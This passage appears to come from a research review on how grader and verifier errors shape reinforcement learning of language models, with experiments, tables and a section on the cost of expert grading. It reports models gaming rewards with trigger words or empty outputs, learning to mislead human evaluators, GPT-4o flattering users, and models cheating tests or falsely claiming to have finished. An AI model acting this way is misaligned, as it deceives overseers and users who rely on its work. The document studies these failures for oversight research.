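In their tolerance experiments, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted around the correct answer, keeping only those above it or only those below it. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start, so it would have scored higher on any measure based on error rates. Yet training ended worse than with the wider range, especially for OLMo.

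The researchers suggest that a verifier whose accepted range lies on only one side of the truth pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the policy's answers scatter around the value it aims for, with a typical error of 5%. If the verifier accepts anything within 10% of the truth on either side, a policy that aims for the truth gets 95% of its answers accepted, while one that aims 5% too high gets only 84%. The verifier accepts some wrong answers, but the truth is still the best target. If the verifier accepts only answers from the truth up to 10% above it, aiming for the truth gets 48% accepted and aiming 5% too high gets 68%, so the policy does better by overestimating.

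A human grader who forgives only overstatement likewise gives the writer a reason to overstate, whereas one who forgives small mistakes in either direction still leaves the writer a reason to be accurate.

### Why false negatives mostly cause delay

When a verifier accepts some wrong answers, the policy can earn a high reward without solving the problem. If the verifier's only errors are rejections of correct answers, the policy still has to solve the problem, though it may also have to find a way of presenting the answer that the verifier accepts.

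Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case of this with a verifier that rejected every answer written in English, which at first included almost all correct answers. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic improved as before, but later. OLMo instead got around the rule by filling its answers with repeated English words, which made the language-identification software misidentify their language.

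The two kinds of error can also interact. When the verifier rejected answers in English and accepted any other answer containing "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and so didn't use the English word, and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same rules.

False negatives still harm training. If the verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, rephrasing doesn't help and the policy learns nothing there. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study of the false negatives that a rule-based checker naturally produces. The final score was 51.82 with those errors and 54.46 when the researchers corrected them.

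### Errors outside the policy's reach

The policy can exploit an error only if it sometimes triggers the error by chance. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python". The verifier's error therefore never took effect, and the model learned as if the grades were perfect.

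Some triggers are hard for the model to hit reliably, such as a rule that accepts any answer whose length falls within a certain range. In most runs with this rule, the verifier accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout training, and learning was only slower. Wide ranges did more harm, as did ranges near 300, the length that the model's answers approached in clean training.

A trigger that works only some of the time is also less dangerous. Answers in the "python" style are almost never right, so if the trigger works with probability f, their average reward is about f, while that of ordinary answers is s. Using the trigger raises the reward only while f is greater than s. When the researchers set f to 50%, the trigger helped at first, because the model got only about 20% of the sums right, but an improving policy soon earns more without it. Training followed almost the same course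 as with perfect grades. At 80%, training was much slower, and the Qwen run headed towards collapse before recovering after about step 100. At 100%, ordinary answers can never earn more than the trigger, however good the policy becomes.

Policies also find errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe training against an AI judge that tended to accept any answer with a stock opening phrase. Eventually, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit nothing. The other five did not collapse, which shows how much the outcome depends on whether the policy happens to find an output that triggers the judge's error. In a study that planted eight biases in judges, policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

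### Errors tied to single questions

A systematic error doesn't always give the policy a strategy that works across questions. For example, if the answer key is wrong for one question, the policy can learn to give that wrong answer, but this doesn't increase its reward on other questions.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 mathematics problems, each paired with a wrong answer that the same model had produced, after removing entries whose answers turned out to be right. Training on these answers instead of correct ones lowered scores by 10.0 points on AIME problems and 8.5 on AMC problems (both sets come from American school competitions), as well as by the nine points on MATH-500 mentioned earlier. When they varied the share of wrong answers, the average loss grew steadily from 1.5 points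 at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

Training on wrong answers did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. It still improved the model's first attempts, but with several attempts per problem, the trained model solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained one. Its answers also became shorter. Using random integers between 1 and 1,000 as answer keys did far more damage, and the trained model scored below the untrained one. With half the keys wrong, the best of five algorithms designed to cope with noise did about as well as standard GRPO, and remained more than three points below the result with clean keys on MATH-500.

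A policy seems able to partly exploit these wrong keys, although Gupta and Joshi count them among the errors it cannot exploit. Zhu and Kang report that the policy's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, because the wrong keys matched mistakes it already tended to make. The policy earned undeserved reward on individual questions, but it had no single habit that would earn that reward on every question, which may be why its scores fell short instead of collapsing.

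Human errors in training data have a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples used to train models to translate questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained errors. Five base models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

Errors in software tests did less harm in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which used 250 short Python tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. Zhang trained one group of models on these tests and another on a larger set of about 105 tests per task, using five random seeds for each group. After 400 steps, the models trained on the weak tests were earning 8.37 points more reward than the other group. On other tasks, scored with the larger set of tests, they were 0.20 points behind, with an upper limit of 0.75 points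 on the estimated gap.

Zhang also checked all 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. About 48% were truly wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the larger set or disagreements about conventions. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The untrained models had already been making the same mistakes, so the weak tests mainly failed to correct them. A right program and a wrong one earn the same reward if both pass, so the reward does not favour the wrong one.

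The result is only partly reassuring. Both sets of models gained less than three points on new tasks of the same kind, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a quarter or more of that gain. The models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

After reviewing such studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The structure determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and the rate affects how much is lost within each outcome. They caution that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy use a Qwen model, and that most of the tasks are mathematical. Qwen models may not be typical. In one study they describe, researchers first trained six models on examples of which 1.2% contained reward hacking. Only two then began to hack substantially, and both were Qwen models. This is less of a problem for the planted-error experiments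 and the leaky-test study because they also used other model families.

### When the graders are people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human graders leave a model less to exploit, since a person can notice that an answer consists of the word "Certainly" and a wrong number. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on human judgments, usually through a reward model. The tests used two 7-billion-parameter models.

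One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In one training run, its rewards came from a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. In another, they came from a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments. A different model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote a few simple tests of their own.

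The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python, to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong human verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
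|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two easiest program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. After training with the task-specific reward model, the readers' judgments were less accurate than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and its wrong answers were more convincing after training.

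The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. Evaluators found this code hard to read, so they relied on tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the program written after training passed the evaluators' own tests but only 26.8% of the full tests. The program written before training failed the evaluators' tests but passed 58.3% of the full tests.

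The programmers spent slightly longer on outputs produced after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers trained with the true reward instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to have come from errors in the training reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

However, the conditions favoured the models. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than most people can read in three minutes, and the readers were wrong about 40% of the time even before training. The programming result contrasts with Zhang's finding that weak tests did little harm, but Wen and colleagues used much harder problems and rewarded programs for passing just the two easiest tests, so correct programs were harder to find and wrong ones were more likely to be accepted.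 By the formula above, a trigger increases reward most under these conditions.

Later experiments with AI graders had a similar result. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against judges that could reason before grading. The policies' outputs also fooled the separate "gold" judge that the researchers had trusted as a check, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, made them angrier and urged them to act impulsively. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had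 limited sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. None of them tested for sycophancy, the other test results generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the trial. The trial had the same weakness as the new reward, because both measured whether users were pleased.

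The case does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. OpenAI's account is an early assessment without published measurements. Still, the case shows that an exploitable error can get past a large developer's checks.

### The objection from noisy labels

Neural networks can learn even when most of their training labels are wrong. Rolnick and colleagues' digit classifiers still worked when random labels outnumbered correct ones by a hundred to one. One might therefore expect biased graders to reduce accuracy only slightly.

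But those random labels were spread evenly, so the correct digit remained the most common label. Suppose instead that 55% of annotators read a 7 with a bar through it as a 4, and 45% read it correctly. A classifier trained on their labels will learn to label it a 4, and a larger dataset will make it more confident in that error. This happens with far fewer wrong labels than in Rolnick's experiment because the wrong labels all give the same digit.

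A classifier also has no influence over which images it sees, whereas a policy writes the outputs that graders assess. So a grading error that affects 5% of outputs at the start of training can affect nearly all of them by the end.

The objection is stronger when it is based on the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. The formula given earlier for Dr. GRPO implies that with a penalty of β = 0.25, training can multiply the odds of an accepted output by e^(1/β), or about 55. If the verifier accepts only outputs with a certain flaw, training raises their share from 0.1% to about 5%, or from 5% to 74%, depending on how often the reference model produces them. With β = 0.05, nearly all outputs end up with the flaw, even if it started at 0.1%.

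So a strong penalty protects against errors that the reference model hardly ever triggers, but it holds back right answers just as much. If the reference model solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time, the same penalty also keeps its success rate at about 5% or below. Because training multiplies the odds of every accepted output equally, the mix of accepted outputs does not change. If a model starts with five convincing wrong answers for every right one, it will end with the same ratio, whatever the penalty.

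### Which mistakes remain

Training a model on approval can make it more accurate while making its remaining mistakes harder to find. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that optimisation concentrates an AI system's errors among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. They are concerned with AI agents that research the safety of later AI systems, where much of the work has no clear standard of success and people make systematic errors in judging it.

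Suppose a reviewer accepts all correct outputs, catches obvious mistakes and misses subtle ones. Training then removes the outputs the reviewer rejects and keeps the rest in the same proportions.

| Task | Right | Obvious mistake | Subtle mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Easier, after training | 86% | 0% | 14% |
| Harder, before training | 10% | 60% | 30% |
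| Harder, after training | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Accuracy improves on both tasks, but the share of mistakes the reviewer catches falls from 75% to zero on the easier task and from 67% to zero on the harder one. After training, the reviewer approves every output on the harder task, although three in four are wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument, not an experiment, and real training does not remove every obvious mistake. Wen and colleagues measured a rise in accepted wrong answers, as the argument predicts, but their models did not become noticeably more accurate. Results from newer models on coding tasks that no honest program can pass also fit the argument. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show how the models behave when they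 cannot succeed, but not which grades during training led to that behavior.

Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss, and science usually corrects them when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test. They doubt this kind of correction will work for judgments about whether an AI system is safe to release, because the first sign of a mistake may be the harm the judgment was supposed to prevent.

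## Can training get past errors that all graders share?

When all graders make the same mistake, hiring more of them doesn't help, and training can spread the mistake through the policy's outputs. Researchers have tried correcting for graders' weaknesses, training on flawed grades in the hope that the model learns something better, giving graders AI assistance, and designing debates that still work when some human judgments are wrong.

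### Correcting for unreliable graders

Standard Bradley–Terry training treats every annotator as equally reliable on every question. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a paper from a 2024 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes adjusting the formula for how well an annotator's choice is likely to match the annotator's true preference. One possible adjustment, which *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes in its review of crowdsourced rankings, gives each annotator k a trust parameter αₖ:

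P(annotator k prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−αₖ(s₁ − s₂))

With α = 1 this is the usual formula. If one answer deserves a score one point higher than the other, an annotator with α = 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, one with α = 0.25 picks it 56%, and one with α = −1 picks it 27%. When α is negative, the fit treats the annotator's choice of one answer as evidence for the other.

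Trust can also vary with the question. An annotator without medical training might get a low α for drug interactions and a normal one for grammar. Their choices about drug interactions then influence the scores less, so the reward model learns more from questions they could judge. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the workshop paper's method produced preference models that gave more weight to factuality than those from existing methods.

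We still have to decide how much to trust each annotator. Estimating this trust, α, from the comparisons themselves works when a few bad annotators disagree with many good ones. But multiplying every α and every score by −1 leaves the predicted choices unchanged. When most annotators share a mistake, the fit therefore treats the mistake as correct and gives a lower α to the few who avoid it. Methods that look for inconsistent feedback, such as that of Huang, Zong and colleagues in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, also miss shared mistakes, because these produce consistent feedback.

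Answer length is a smaller example of the same problem. Suppose each extra paragraph raises an answer's true quality by λ and adds a further δ of undeserved appeal to annotators. With α = 1, the effect of an extra paragraph on their choices depends only on the sum λ + δ. If the sum is 0.5, each paragraph may add 0.5 in quality with no bias, or nothing in quality with a bias of 0.5. More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not separate λ from δ. The earlier study of lawyers who preferred longer work did not settle whether that work was better or the lawyers were biased toward length.

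### Why behaviour doesn't separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer who sees only the actions has to work out both. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, so the behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. More data cannot help, because the proof assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

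Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here because some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and simply acts this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and always picks the worst action.

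A realistic account of human wants and biases is more complex than any of these. Another account, in which the wants are reversed and the planner reverses them back, is about as complex as the realistic one. This part of the argument is less formal than the rest because the complexity of an explanation depends on the programming language used to write it.

They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people value or how they err, and that these cannot come from behaviour alone. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests they share such assumptions. A developer might assume, for example, that annotators do not value length for its own sake. On technical questions, the developer can also get outside information by checking the answer itself.

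Adding graders does not remove the ambiguity. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, note that if we add any amount to the true answer and subtract it from every grader's error, all the grades stay the same. Disagreement between graders therefore shows how their errors differ but not the error they share, which is the term b in the earlier formula for averaging grades.

### How accurate must the correction be?

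Even with the right assumptions, a developer's model of the graders will be slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much such errors matter when a computer infers a person's reward function from demonstrations. They first show that if the person can choose from a continuous range of actions, then for any dataset and any assumed model of the person, the true model could be almost identical to the assumed one and the inferred reward could still have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

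But that person has to deviate from the assumed model at exactly the actions that happened to be recorded, which real people are unlikely to do. Hong and colleagues put more weight on their second result. It assumes that the probability of each action changes smoothly with the reward, in a sense that a constant c measures. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

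where the error in the model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed choices. Halving that error halves the limit. In their experiments, with simulated biases and with real people playing a simple landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

This result is less reassuring when c is small. If we apply it to a single Bradley–Terry comparison in which the scores can differ by at most one point, c is about 0.2 and the multiplier 2/c is about 10. If the scores can differ by up to 4.6 points, enough for annotators to choose one answer 99% of the time, the multiplier is about 200. The result also limits only the error in the reward function, not the harm from training on it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small errors in a reward, and a policy that searches for exploitable errors could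 amplify them too.

A rough correction for a known bias may still be much better than none, though it can't help with biases nobody has noticed. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people make only random errors led to very poor estimates of what they wanted. Knowing the type of bias, such as short-sightedness, often helped a lot even when its estimated strength was wrong. A developer who knows that graders overvalue length could therefore benefit from correcting for it without knowing exactly how much they overvalue it.

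### Learning more than the supervisor knows

A model may already know that a grader is wrong, because it learned the relevant facts from text before anyone graded it. Flawed grades might then be enough to show the model which task people want done, and it could do the task better than the graders can. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

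PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the small supervisor scores 60%, the large student 70% and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, PGR is 50%. A student that only imitates its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the weakest supervisors were roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much earlier model. The tasks covered 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

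| Task | PGR with ordinary training | PGR with the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | About 50% for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | From near zero for the weakest supervisors to over 40% for small gaps | Higher, especially for large gaps |
| Predicting preferences | About 10%, rarely above 20% | 30–40% |

On language tasks, the improvement came from an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. On chess, the researchers used a chain of increasingly large models, each labelling examples for the next. The figure for preferences required both extra training on the chatbot text and stopping at the best moment, which the researchers found using correct labels that a real developer wouldn't have.

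The weakest result was on predicting preferences, which is what a reward model does, so it is the closest to the training described here. Burns and colleagues also did not train a policy against their reward models. A reward model can outperform its supervisor on fixed examples and still have errors that a policy learns to exploit.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied post-training itself, using small models and people under time pressure to simulate unreliable supervision. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* suggests that, when people's judgments are weak, it may be better to improve the examples a model imitates than to train on comparisons between its answers.

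### Do students copy their supervisors' mistakes?

Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their supervisors' errors. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, but the students often agreed noticeably more often than that. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 85% of the time, the student must copy at least half of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks.

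However, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that large models struggle to imitate the errors of small ones, at least when they train on limited data. They warn that this may not hold for human errors, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say.

More recent theory helps explain why this matters. Li and Cai analyse a simple student that learns by linear regression. Write the supervisor's answers as the truth plus an error e, and split e into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. In their main case,

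student's error = A + (size of the representable part)²

where A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The student filters out mistakes it cannot represent and inherits the others in full. Li and Cai give an example in which supervisors have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 if most of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 if most of it lies inside. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the supervisors' accuracy alone.

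*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for another form of linear regression. The student can filter out much of the teacher's random variation, but the teacher's blind spots limit how well the student can perform. Other theories of how students surpass teachers also need something to keep the student from fitting the labels too closely. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists stopping training early and heavier regularisation, which discourages complicated fits, among the conditions used in earlier work.

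Linear regression is far simpler than a language model, so these results help explain the mechanism but don't predict how strong the effect would be in a language model. But a language model can probably represent common human mistakes easily, because they appear throughout its training text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes weak-to-strong gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that the student and supervisor each know things the other does not. A model that learned chemistry from chemists' papers has less knowledge to add on questions that all chemists get wrong.

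Systematic errors can also come from the data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers that rely on a misleading cue, such as a demographic feature that correlates with the right answer in most examples. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where the student is most confident. This should help if the student is less confident when it follows the cue, but it could strengthen a mistake the student shares with the teacher if the student is just as confident in that mistake.

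A developer also needs some correct labels to tell whether weak-to-strong training has worked, though often fewer than the student's complexity would suggest. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical without correct labels. Training on the supervisor's labels gives a student whose squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. Without correct labels, any rule for telling the situations apart is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

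### Training only on easy tasks

A developer could instead avoid unreliable grades by training only on tasks that people can grade well. Anthropic calls this easy-to-hard generalisation and gives the example of a model that trains on easy mathematics problems and then attempts hard ones. The method is most attractive when grades on hard tasks contain systematic errors, because training never rewards the model for reproducing them.

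The grades on easy tasks do not have to be perfect, but small biases in them could carry over to hard tasks. In the earlier model of a grader who responds to polish, polish still raises grades a little on easy tasks, so training on them weakens the preference for polish but does not remove it.

A deeper objection to easy-to-hard training is that easy tasks may not show the model what we want on hard ones. When graders can tell right from wrong, "give the correct answer" and "give the answer the grader will believe" earn the same reward. The two rules differ only on tasks that graders get wrong, and easy-to-hard training leaves those out. Which rule the model follows on those tasks depends on how it generalises, and Anthropic treats the extent of this generalisation as an open research question. A high score on hard problems with known answers would be encouraging, but it would not show which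 rule the model follows when no one knows the answer.

### Giving graders AI assistance

An AI assistant could point out a flaw that every human grader misses. Anthropic describes a process in which developers train assistants with an imperfect reward R, use those assistants to produce a better reward R′, and repeat. This works only if people grade better with the assistant than they would by accepting the AI's answer.

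*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 106 British freelancers. Each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each one, they first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

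The group with the research questions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. The study had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about eight points, so a smaller benefit remains possible. But a second planned analysis found that the group with the research questions gained slightly less confidence in the correct answers.

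Checking GPT-4's answers often made participants more confident in wrong ones. Trust rose in both groups, though less for wrong answers than for right ones. Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, which is weak evidence when a non-expert has only 20 minutes to check. The assistance was also mediocre. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

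An earlier experiment by the same researchers used an older model and 192 people, who each answered four questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could chat with it were right 69% of the time. When people also saw the model's arguments for both options, they reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

These results seem to conflict with a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and suggest that, on factual questions, people may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows the answer to 40% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right 75% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The person alone gets 70%, and the two together get 85%.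 But the person catches the model's mistakes only on questions they could already answer, so someone who knows 5% of the answers catches 5% of the mistakes.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), but harder questions may simply lead to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full.

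The two experiments tested simple forms of assistance on non-experts, with models that are now old. Recchia and colleagues say we can conclude little from the results about stronger methods, but they recommend comparing any new method with simply accepting the model's answer. They know of no published test with a frontier model in which assisted human judges beat that baseline.

More accurate verdicts are also not enough if graders reach them for the wrong reasons. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects solutions in which experts have marked or described the errors. One set contains arguments that correctly call a program faulty but name the wrong fault. If graders reward critiques like these, they teach the assistant to sound critical rather than to find real flaws.

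### A debate that tolerates some human error

In debate, one AI model (Alice) defends a claim, another (Bob) attacks it, and a person judges the small questions on which the argument depends. The theory treats debate as a shortcut through a much longer procedure in which a person would answer every small question. That procedure can handle random human errors by repeating questions, but if people always get a certain question wrong, it has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

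In 2025, Hilton and Irving of the UK AISI proposed a way to handle systematic errors in human answers when it isn't known which answers are wrong. They assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Bob may then pick up to that fraction of the questions and replace people's answers to them with any he likes.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim about a drug, and her argument relies on a question that all pharmacologists get wrong. If the questions that people get wrong make up at most a fraction ε of all questions, Bob can replace those answers with the right ones and defeat her. To defend a true claim, Alice needs an argument that survives any replacement Bob makes. If the debaters have unlimited ability, she can win exactly when such an argument exists. The guarantee is less clear for realistic debaters, because Bob may be unable to identify which answers to replace.

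The rule protects against false claims but also rejects some true ones. A commenter gave the example of a perfect judge who knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice correctly claims that a certain program stops but cannot prove it without the judge. Bob can replace all the answers that bear on this program, because they are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. Alice then loses even though the judge was never wrong. The example assumes that Bob chooses which answers to replace after hearing the claim, as he does in the version of the protocol that Hilton and Irving describe in most detail.

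In that version, the set of questions is too large to write down, so a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, decides whether to reject each question. The protocol resets Cliff every time to keep his decisions consistent, and tests him on sample questions to check that he does not reject too many. Cliff has to work out his whole strategy in advance, which could be very hard. Hilton and Irving do not yet know how to let him develop it during the debate.

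A more basic difficulty is that ε depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters can steer the argument towards unusual ones. If the questions people get wrong come up 100 times as often in debates as they normally would, they make up about half of the total. A developer can record which questions trained debaters ask and define ε over those instead. But the assumption that people are rarely wrong is then much harder to justify, because those questions may be unlike any that people have experience with.

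Another commenter asked how to measure ε without correct answers to check people's answers against. One reply was to put more effort into a sample of questions, for instance by giving a team of experts more time, and count how often the original answers were wrong. This would miss any mistake that the experts share, so the true ε could be higher. The other suggestion was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it slightly. That would show how much human error the method can tolerate, but not whether people's actual error rate is below that level.

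## What does it cost to grade hard work, and what does a small budget do to training?

Debate designers would need teams of experts to check a sample of questions and estimate how often people are wrong. A developer training a model on hard tasks needs grades of similar quality for every output the model produces, and at that volume even a modest price per grade is hard to afford.

### The bill for a small training run

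The arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues needed grades for 256 outputs per step, or 128,000 over 500 steps. A program did the grading, so it cost almost nothing. If an expert spent an hour on each grade, the same run would take 64 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. HealthBench's 186 physicians supplied fewer than half as many grades as this run needed.

The table shows how much grading costs depending on how long each grade takes. The first three times come from experiments described earlier, and the last two are assumptions.

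| Time per grade | Example | Expert hours for 128,000 grades | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Readers in Wen and colleagues' study | 6,400 | $0.6 million |
| 10 minutes | Programmers in the same study | 21,300 | $2.1 million |
| 20 minutes | Freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study | 42,700 | $4.3 million |
| 1 hour | A short piece of professional work | 128,000 | $12.8 million |
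| 40 hours | A research manuscript | 5,120,000 | $512 million |

The $100 is a round figure for illustration, and specialists in some fields charge far more. Hours are a better unit for comparing tasks because they don't depend on pay.

The shorter times also produced poor grades, since the people in both studies were often wrong. A developer who needs trustworthy grades may have to budget for the lower rows of the table.

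### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Checking a mathematical result can cost much more than producing one. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

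An earlier batch of ten solutions was also cheap to find, at roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 each, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts then spent days on the nearly 250-page paper. Scientific American reports that, according to these experts, two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without properly citing them.

OpenAI included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, with many of the 722 manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have such a proof. If that share applies to the 372 problems, about 216 still need human readers to check them. One expert would need more than four years to do this, assuming a working week for each problem. A week is probably too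 little for the most important claims, since major results normally take months or years to gain acceptance.

Problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae credits outside experts with finding the errors, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority.

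Few people are qualified to read any given manuscript. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. When she asked ChatGPT about the results, it labelled at least one high-profile proof a hallucination. After a cheap grade like this, someone still has to find out whether ChatGPT or the proof is wrong.

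### What a formal check leaves to people

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* gives times for another of OpenAI's results, a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Seventeen hours is very little computing time for checking a solution to a famous open problem.

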